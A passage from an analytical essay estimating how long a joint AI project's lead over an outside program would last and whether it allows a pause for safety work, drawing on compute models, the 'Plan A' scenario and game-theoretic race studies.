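A follower six months behind with a tenth of the compute seems likely to need eight months to a year to catch up. A joint project that plans around the full year is relying on the most optimistic estimate in that range.

### If the leader slows down without stopping

A joint project may prefer to slow down, keeping some of its researchers on capability while most of its chips do something else. Suppose it advances at a steady ν points a month. The leader now adds ν to the gap each month while the follower removes a + δG, so the gap changes by ν − a − δG. It drifts towards the size at which these cancel out:

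resting gap = (ν − a) / δ.

If ν is larger than a, the resting gap is above zero and the follower never overtakes. Diffusion alone can't put the follower ahead, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes, provided the leader doesn't reach its goal first.

In the earlier example, the follower's own research adds 0.41 points a month. If the leader slows from 2 points a month to 1, it keeps its lead for good, but the gap shrinks from 12 points towards 4.5, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.8. If the leader slows to 0.3 points a month, it loses its lead after about 21 months, having gained a little over 6 points. It would reach a goal 5 points away in less than 17 months, before the follower caught up.

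In Gan's full model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and it could cut this share to about 0.86% without ever being behind. The follower's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's full speed, so by the square-root rule the leader can match it with 0.5 × 0.131², or 0.0086, of its compute. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5% and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, it loses its lead after about 20 months. If it spends 0.85% on capability research, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, in month 47.

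The limit is this low only if the follower's own research is very weak. The same rule gives a limit of 5% if the follower's research is worth a tenth of the leader's compute, and 25% if it is worth half. The limit is 50% if the follower has as much compute as the leader, so the leader could not slow down at all without eventually losing its lead.

A leader can also stay ahead and still have little time to respond. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that puts 5% of its compute into capability research keeps its lead throughout, but at the worst point an outside program would need only 4.5 months to catch up. If the leader took three months to restart at full speed, it would have six weeks to notice a problem and decide what to do. With the smallest share of compute that keeps it ahead, the catch-up time falls almost to zero.

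On the other hand, a leader that has been overtaken may still win. In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it after a year, but then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. When the leader restarts, it reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would still matter if it could do something decisive during those two years. A follower with more chips would also be much harder for the leader to pass again.

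### Why waiting uses up the time

When both sides pause, the follower's catch-up time falls as its chips accumulate. Gan estimates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarts on the first day of the pause, 10.3 if it restarts after six months, 8.6 after a year, 7.1 after eighteen months and 5.7 after two years.

Monitoring that was fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. Suppose the joint project's monitoring would take ten months to reveal a restarted program. If the program restarted on the first day of the pause, the joint project would find out two months before being overtaken. If it restarted a year into the pause, the joint project would find out more than a month after being overtaken.

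Catch-up time falls more steeply for a follower that relies on its own research, because growing compute speeds up research but not diffusion. A follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of a pause, 2.4 months after a year and 1.2 months after two years.

All these figures assume that the follower has paused too. They would apply to a state that left the joint project after keeping its promises for a while, or to a rival that agreed to stop and then changed its mind. An outside program has made no such promise. If it keeps working, its twelve months begin on the day the joint project stops, and it catches up after a year. The follower that paused would still be 8.6 months behind then. With Gan's inputs, twelve months is therefore the longest the joint project could stop completely without losing its lead to an outside program, and the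 time needed to restart counts toward those twelve months.

A state with an outside program might have a small research team that has made little progress, but plenty of chips that it uses for ordinary services. Each delivery of chips would shorten the time it needs to catch up, even though its AI capability would barely change from year to year. An analyst would therefore need to track its chips as well as its models.

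### The covert project in Plan A

The longest estimates are for a project that has to stay hidden. Under the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and control the supply of new chips, so a secret program would have only the few chips that inspectors missed. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts these at up to 1.5% of the total and says that a project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. The team's best guess is that it would have about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

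Gan's assumptions lead to a figure similar to a decade, even though a covert project would start close to superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 in the same scenario without the deal. By the square-root rule, a thirtieth of the compute gives about 18% of the research speed. The leader would need 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI, but its research capacity would nearly triple on the way. With capacity fixed at the starting level, the same work would take about 32 months. At 18% of that speed, it would take a little over 14 years.

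That calculation assumes the covert project gets no outside help, but Plan A would give it a lot, because the plan makes nearly all AI research public so that each side can check the other. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form. The figure would fall to 24% if researchers' methods stayed secret and auditors could report only approved findings, and to 7% if auditors and researchers worked in near-total isolation. Taking 38% off the 14 years leaves about nine.

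The team members disagree on how worried to be about covert projects. The co-author puts the risk that one overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other side's hand, at around 20%. An excerpt from the scenario that AI Futures Project published puts a covert project's chance of success below 10%. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and that substantial uncertainty remains. A discussion below it quotes the scenario's estimate that a Chinese covert project could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute. By the square-root rule, the top of that range would allow research almost four times as fast as the bottom.

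Critics mostly dispute that compute sets the pace. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader, commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, compares the covert project's chips with the human brain. If running a brain takes about a petaFLOP per second (10^15 arithmetic steps), the chips could run more than a million brains, and the project would lack only the right algorithm.

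*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements in AI design that greatly reduce the compute needed have been rare. People have tried for a long time to build AI that works like a brain, without success, which suggests that it is hard. This argument is reasonable about the past, but it is weaker in a world like Plan A's, which deliberately holds back algorithmic progress and grows mainly by adding chips, because more easy improvements would be left for someone to find.

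Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* develops that objection. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of governments then bans those it considers too dangerous. A defector could use all the banned techniques at once. Forethought argues that, with the huge stock of chips the plan allows companies and countries to build up, a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week.

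Forethought and AI Futures Project seem to be describing different defectors, so both estimates could be right. Forethought's estimate of a week is for a defector who takes over a large number of legal chips, while AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade is for one with only hidden chips. The decade also depends on when the deal begins. AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after the Automated Coder, when less work remains. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the distance from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes 15 months and the second half takes 3.

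Plan A's figure of a decade therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary outside program, which needn't hide, has all of its own chips, can keep buying more, and can learn from whatever the joint project releases. The eight months to a year estimated above is a much better starting point. The longer figure would apply only if the joint project had first obtained inspections and control over the outsider's chips, which would require either the outsider's cooperation or very tight control of the chip supply.

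### When AI does the research

If a leader's AI speeds up its research, its lead could grow even if its compute advantage stayed the same. The leader has better models and more chips to run them on, so it can use more and better automated researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years.

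Adding AI researchers does not speed up progress in proportion to their number. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project considers a case where AIs as productive as the best human researchers make the pool of research talent a thousand times larger. Progress speeds up only 25 times, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. A follower with few chips would be held back because it could run fewer AI researchers and would have less compute for their experiments.

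In Gan's model, a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast with top-expert AI as with the Automated Coder. If a follower stayed exactly six months behind a leader moving at full speed, the capability gap would be about 12 times as wide after 18 months as at the start. An official watching the gap would conclude that the leader was pulling away.

Although the gap grows much wider, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9 when both sides go at full speed. The follower gets the same research boost as the leader did at each level of ability, and its compute is also growing, so it can cross the wider gap in less time. Gan assumes that the boost depends only on a program's own level. If a leader could use its AI to find methods that a follower could not rediscover with weaker models, the catch-up time might grow instead.

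The time needed to catch up would also depend on who can use the leader's best models. An outsider that can rent them could use them for its own research, and one that steals them gets AI researchers along with the models' other capabilities. A joint project that keeps its strongest models inside and guards them well would keep more of its advantage, but it would give up the income and goodwill from sharing them. Even then, it has the advantage only while its AI is doing capability research. If it pauses that research to work on safety, the outsider's AI continues to speed up the outsider's research.

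## Deciding whether the lead is long enough not to hurry

A joint project has no reason to hurry if it can finish the safety work it wants, and still deal with a surprise, before the outside program catches up. In months, the test is

catch-up time > safety time + response time.

Safety time is how long the project wants to hold back capability research while it works on safety. Response time is how long it needs to notice that the outsider is moving faster than expected and then to restart capability research.

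An outsider six months behind with a tenth of the compute would probably need eight months to a year to catch up. If the project would take two months to notice a surprise and three to restart, it has three to seven months for safety work. That is enough if the project wants two months for this work, but not if it wants a year.

A project that fails this test may still be able to split its safety time into several stops. In the earlier example based on Gan's formula, where most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a six-month stop shrinks the gap from 12 points to 3.7. Six months at full speed then widen it to 8.3, because a follower that is close behind has little left to copy. The project could repeat this cycle without losing its lead, although at the end of each later stop the follower would be only three or four months from catching up. Splitting the time doesn't help against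 a follower that relies on its own research, because that follower advances just as fast when it is close behind, and the project never regains the lead it loses during a stop. The test then applies to the project's total safety time.

Failing the test is not enough reason to hurry, because racing is dangerous too. Gan considers a leader deciding whether to restart after discovering that a rival is advancing in secret. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to the leader and control over the outcome is worth another 4, half of which it could expect to recover by restarting. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the rival advances and 40% if both do. With a 60% chance of survival, restarting gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That exceeds the 0.6 lost to development and the 0.2 lost to extra risk to survival, so the leader should restart. Gan chose these values for illustration. With the risks from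 the main simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader does better to wait until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

### How much time safety work needs

Safety time is the least certain term in the test. The project can rehearse its own restart, and estimates of a given outsider's catch-up time differ by months, whereas plans for safety work differ by years. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) imagines ten years of safety work if countries cooperate closely, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if only a leading company is willing to use its lead for safety. These figures describe how much time politics might allow, so they don't show how much would be enough.

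Some of the work may also have to be done before a developer starts using its lead. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (July 2017) lists difficulties that could use up that lead. The commentary published with it argues that a developer probably needs to have spent the preceding years steering towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. If so, a project that reaches the frontier with a system that is harder to align could stop for a year and still not have time to fix it.

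Gan's numbers give a feel for how much depends on guesses. In the main scenario, developing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader stops at the start and moves its capability-research compute into safety, each month removes about 17% of the remaining danger. Danger here means cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of catastrophe. Bringing it down from H₀ to H₁ then takes

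safety time = ln(H₀ / H₁) / 0.186 months.

| Chance of catastrophe the project would accept | Safety time in months | Safety time if the research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 14 | 28 |

These times leave out the danger from the outsider's AI and a small risk during the pause. A project with three to seven months available can reach only the 40% row, and only if the more optimistic column is right. No experiment supports the 17%. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to AI Futures Project's judgement that independent risk assessments with a government cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

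### What a lead is worth against a hostile rival

The test assumes that the outsider will take the lead if it can. How hard it tries depends partly on how much it would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team in a race to build the first powerful AI has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

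A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, measures how much worse a team finds its rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower has two options:

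- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. This is worth almost s − Δ.

Cutting safety pays when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is therefore

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

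This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with public capabilities.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower would undercut it, because the follower's payoff would be almost 0.5 if it cut its own safety and only 0.4 if it let the leader win.

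If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.2, the ratio of lead to enmity is 1.5, so the leader can choose full safety. The follower would get at most 0.7 by undercutting and 0.8 by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero.

The formula can be turned into months because capability and safety are on the same scale. A lead of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would take the joint project 12 months and the outsider needs 6 months to catch up, Δ is 0.5. Full safety is then affordable whenever

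catch-up time ≥ enmity × safety time.

At maximum enmity, this is the same test as at the start of the section, but with the response time left out. At an enmity of 0.5, a catch-up time of six months is enough for a year of safety work, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. This is an argument for the benefits that Forethought would offer non-members, provided the non-members believe the promises.

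The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster in the model is 83% with five teams and 67% with two. Merging four of five teams into a joint project would therefore reduce the danger even if the fifth stayed out.

One weakness of the model is that each team's capability is fixed, so a team can gain speed by taking risks but not by spending more. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly criticize the model for leaving out the incentives behind investment. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. They are more likely to choose the faster pace when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still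 speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because the two countries start level, this second model describes a close race and can't show how large a lead would end the race.

### When a follower gives up

The economists Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied that problem in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. They considered two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. One starts slightly earlier, and neither can work faster than the other. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two if both stayed to the end.

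In this case the follower drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. The follower could win by luck, but the leader would always be more likely to win. The leader will also be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival, and it will never quit after that. The follower can foresee this, so it never starts.

The race can continue if the follower has a way to leapfrog the leader. When the work has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader and become the favourite for the second. In AI, an outsider that was well behind with the old training method could leapfrog the leader by finding a new method first.

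Delays in learning what a rival is doing also keep firms racing. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the pace it would choose alone. If the firms are level and close to the finish, both sprint.

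With a one-step lead, each firm has to be unpredictable. If the leader always took single steps, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would drop out, and the leader would have no reason to sprint. Suppose the prize is 100, a sprint costs 20 and a single step costs 8, with the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. A sprint gives the follower an even chance of the prize, worth 50, but only if the leader takes a single step. The follower therefore breaks even when the leader takes a single step 40% of the time and sprints the other 60%. The leader does equally well with either choice when the follower sprints 24% of the time. So a leader one step ahead still hurries more often than not.

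The lead a project needs depends on how much ground a rival can gain without being seen. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, halving the delay in observing a rival's progress halves the lead needed to make the follower give up. A joint project that learns of an outsider's progress sooner can therefore manage with a shorter lead, which may be easier to arrange.

When progress is uncertain, distance has a more gradual effect. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where the leader works harder and both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up. An outsider making only a modest effort could therefore still push the joint project into hurrying, especially if the gap is closing.

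*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If AI races were like this, a joint project with a secure lead could ignore outsiders completely.

There is good reason to doubt that a trailing AI program would drop out the way a firm does in a patent race. The firm quits because the patent leaves little for whoever comes second, so it can't recover its costs. An AI program that comes second still ends up with powerful AI, and a state may pay for that whether or not it makes a profit. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a leader can't preempt its rival if the race is profitable for both firms even when both stay in. A joint project probably shouldn't plan on the outsider giving up. The finding that effort rises as rivals get closer is easier to apply, since it doesn't depend on anyone quitting.

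### How a rival changes the best pace

Gan uses simulations to quantify the pressure from a rival six months behind. The simulations run from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts. In them, the leader devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety.

| Situation | Share of compute on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
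| No foreign rival, one rule for all domestic companies | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Rival six months behind, smallest share that keeps the lead | 0.85% | 47 | 72% |
| Rival six months behind, best share | 2.5% | 38 | 57% |
| Rival six months behind, both at full speed | 50% | 18 | 80% |

The best share is about 40 times as large with the rival as without one, but still only a twentieth of the share in a full race. So in Gan's scenario, a project with a rival this far behind has reason to go faster than it would with no rivals, but little reason to go as fast as possible.

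The 0.06% and the 2.5% solve different problems. Both minimise accumulated danger plus a small delay penalty of 0.25% a month. Gan counts only danger from the domestic companies' AI to get the 0.06%, but for the 2.5% also counts danger from the rival's AI and requires the leader to stay ahead until it finishes. At 0.06%, the rival would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

A share of only 0.85% is enough to stay ahead. The best share, 2.5%, is higher because Gan assumes that the first side to finish ends the danger from both, so a faster leader shortens the time in which the rival's AI could cause a catastrophe. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival also finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 83% with the 2.5% share and 72% with the 0.85% share. A project that doubts it could neutralise the outsider's AI therefore has much less reason to go faster than staying ahead requires.

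The timing of safety work also matters. If the leader stops for 12 months at the start and moves its research compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. This uses up the whole catch-up time, so a real project would have to stop for less. A rule that slows the leader whenever monthly risk gets too high raises the chance of catastrophe to 97%, because the leader slows down near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival almost catches up.

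This is awkward for Forethought, which wants the joint project to have breathing space during the intelligence explosion itself. But Gan's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the whole transition takes 18 months at full speed. If it takes 36, the best moment for the leader to pause is about 15 months in, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. The second is that a month of safety research is equally useful at every stage. If researchers learn much more from advanced models than from early ones, a later pause would look better. A project that plans to pause late should run the test with the catch-up time it expects at that date, not today's.

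### How much of the racing comes from the prize

The 50% share in a full race is an input taken from an AI Futures Project example. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to explain why companies would go that fast. With three companies, arriving early improves each one's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company also counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.

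When the three companies compete for a prize for speed and don't count all the danger they add, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the pace for all three, it is 6%. Removing the prize first lowers the chance to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the two. If the companies first have to count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders, is about 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average is 44%.

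A joint project removes both incentives among its members, but it could still be competing with the outsider for a prize. In Gan's model, the incentive to race for that prize weakens slowly as the lead grows. An extra month of head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to a company's chance of winning if the two companies are level, and about 1.5 if it is already a year ahead. In the patent race with delayed information, by contrast, a two-step lead ends the contest.

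These figures are not measurements of a real market, because Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies would settle on 50%. The figures also describe a commercial prize, and a state that expects to control the world by finishing first might respond quite differently to a year's lead. Nobody has good evidence on how such a state would respond.

### How much lead people ask for

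Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out two scenarios for competition between the United States and China. In the favourable one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, after the United States has tightened chip controls and acted against Chinese companies that distil American models. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, which fits what Harris and Vickers found about close rivals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors and protect its models from copying.

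Anthropic doesn't base its lead of 12 to 24 months on how long safety work would take, but the test can be applied to that lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the controls also stopped all diffusion, Gan's formula for a follower that relies on its own research gives a catch-up time of about 17 months for a 12-month lead and 22 months for a 24-month lead. Subtracting five months for the response leaves 12 to 17 months for safety work.

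According to the earlier table, 12 months would bring the chance of catastrophe below 20%, and 17 months below 10%. If safety research is half as productive, even 17 months would not bring it down to 20%. So a lead of the size Anthropic wants could be ample or far too short, depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

All of this assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety, and there are reasons to doubt that. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies are still releasing much stronger models in 2028 and their lead is growing, so they don't appear to be using it to slow down. Anthropic describes the lead as breathing room for democracies to set rules and norms, which needn't include a pause for safety research. It also says the competition has no finish line. If so, a leader may always feel it needs its lead for something other than safety.

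Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into plans that need less political will than international cooperation or a lead secured by the US government, and stresses the role of staff and leaders inside AI companies. These priorities suggest that Greenblatt does not expect governments to secure years of lead and devote them to safety.

Racing companies may also respond to safety gains by moving faster. In Gan's model of three companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace. But the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61% in response, so the chance falls only to 66%.

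A joint project contains no rival companies, but its members will have other uses for its chips. In Gan's simulation of a 12-month pause against a rival six months behind, moving the spare compute into safety gives the 29% chance of catastrophe mentioned above. If all the leader's compute goes to customers instead, the chance is 71%, and the leader loses its lead. Members could guard against this by agreeing, before any pause begins, how much compute will go to safety research during it.

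## Judging whether being behind makes the outside program take more risks

A longer lead gives the joint project more time, but it can also change how the outsider behaves. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. That result depends on the follower knowing that it can win only by taking fewer safety precautions than the leader. If progress depends partly on luck, a follower that expects to lose may choose to take more risks.

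### A hostile follower with a real chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models such a gamble. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the paper, which is still preliminary. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each starts with some level of knowledge about it and has a fixed chance in every period of moving up one level, to a maximum of three. Each state also decides whether to deploy the technology, and which version.

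An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of what a state knows is more likely to cause a disaster than one it understands well. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work, so both states would like to reach that level before deploying anything. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity, between 0 and 1, so even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

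A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why distance matters. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits, which is worth −e. If it rushes out the best version it has, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise it still loses. One attempt is therefore worth −d − e(1 − p − d), and rushing is better than waiting when

e > d / (p + d).

These invented figures keep the risk of disaster the same and change only the chance of winning.

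| Follower's position | Chance that a rushed attempt wins | Chance that it causes a disaster | Enmity above which rushing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Further behind | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Far behind | 2% | 10% | 0.83 |

A follower that is far behind gives up unless it thinks losing is nearly as bad as the disaster, but one that is close behind will take risks even if it thinks losing is much less bad than the disaster.

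The simplification ignores the follower's chance of catching up while it waits and the chance that the leader causes a disaster first, but its results are close to the full model's. In an example where enmity is 0.3 and half of the follower's attempts end the race, the follower rushes until the risk of disaster reaches 15% under the simple rule and about 17% in the full model.

A follower that catches up can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, this cuts the risk of disaster from 11% per attempt to 1%. They compare the situation to a foot race, in which runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far behind to win honestly might cut a corner.

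The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that whether a follower takes more risks when behind depends on its capability and the enmity between the sides. If enmity is moderate or the follower isn't very capable, it holds back while behind, and danger rises if it catches up because both sides then start deploying. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it rushes while behind, and danger falls if it catches up. A joint project that pulled slightly ahead of a hostile rival could therefore make that rival more reckless, and would have to pull much further ahead before the rival gave up.

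A reckless follower can make the leader reckless too. A disaster caused by the follower's AI would harm both, so the leader may deploy a riskier version of its own AI to win before that happens. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the logic of preventive war. An outside program with only a small chance of overtaking a joint project can therefore still create race pressure.

Safety research can backfire in the same model. With enmity at 0.3, if each state's most capable version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it at any stage. If researchers cut that risk to 16%, both states deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. A joint project that shares safety research with a cautious outsider should therefore worry about small improvements that make a dangerous system just safe enough for the outsider to deploy. If the outsider is already rushing,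 the same research reduces the danger.

### Models in which a racing follower is less dangerous

Racing from behind adds no danger in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. In one equilibrium, the follower races while the leader waits for either safety research or the follower to catch up.

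The two models differ in who benefits from safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms share one threshold, so whatever anyone learns about safety protects both. In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state has to learn for itself, and a follower knows less about making any given version safe. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits an outsider that reads and uses the joint project's safety research, while Stafford and colleagues' model better fits a secretive military program that builds quickly and ignores that research.

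Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure chosen after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues find four cases.

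| Case | Leader | Follower | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing |
| Trust | Does what the follower does | Does what the leader does | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

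A joint project that plans to use its lead for safety should worry about subversion, in which the follower races while the leader pauses. If both pause, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the follower has 12%. With one of the levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use, the follower can raise its chance to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −2. Racing is then worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.21, to the follower, while pausing is worth only 0.12.

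The leader still does better to pause, with an expected payoff of 0.51 against 0.45 for racing. Racing would reduce the danger from the follower but add more from the leader, raising the chance of catastrophe from about 6% if only the follower races to 15% if both do. Here a reckless follower gives the leader no reason to hurry, unlike in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a leader that wins quickly also prevents the follower's later attempts.

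The models also differ on followers that are far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the further behind the follower is, the worse a catastrophe has to be before it pauses. With the same numbers, a follower level with the leader pauses if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. This threshold is 3.6 for the follower in the example and approaches 4.2 as the gap grows. The threshold rises because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in these formulas, so a follower with almost no chance of winning also has almost no chance of causing harm and loses nothing by racing.

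Real AI programs are expensive, so a program with no hope of catching up would probably save its money. That supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that such a program gives up the race, though it may keep building AI for other reasons.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people who fall behind really behave like this. The researchers paired people from the recruitment site Prolific and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half.

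Unsafe moves also earned more points. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe moves and 2 if both chose unsafe ones. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

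The winner then risked losing everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing it all. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose safe moves more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. Both hypotheses failed. About 56% of moves were unsafe at both risk levels, and the choice of gamble did not predict unsafe moves. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% of moves were unsafe. These percentages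 and the results below are based on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that when a player had just moved safely and was level in the race, the odds that they would play unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe.

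The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had moved safely, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe move. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, against the usual cutoff of 0.05), and only when the analysis adjusts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). The pattern also differed after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

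Even the favourable result is hard to apply to a race with a shared danger, because an unsafe winner in this game could lose its own earnings but couldn't harm the other player. A player who was sure to lose faced no risk and earned more from every unsafe move, so a purely selfish one would always have played unsafe. In a race where a disaster harms everyone, a follower with no chance of winning has a reason to be careful that these players lacked.

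Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) replayed the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Reactions to being ahead or behind varied by model, so that study doesn't show a general tendency either.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that people become reckless in response to others' recklessness than that they become reckless because they are behind. If governments behave similarly, a joint project that visibly cuts corners could encourage the outsider to do the same. But the participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, and a government with advisers and months to think may act differently.

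### What to look for in a particular outsider

Enmity matters most, because in Stafford and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes the race safer. They point out that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to take big risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Analysts could look at whether the outsider's leaders expect to keep their independence and their hold on power if the joint project wins. A government that expects to lose some export markets has much less reason to take risks than one that expects to be overthrown.

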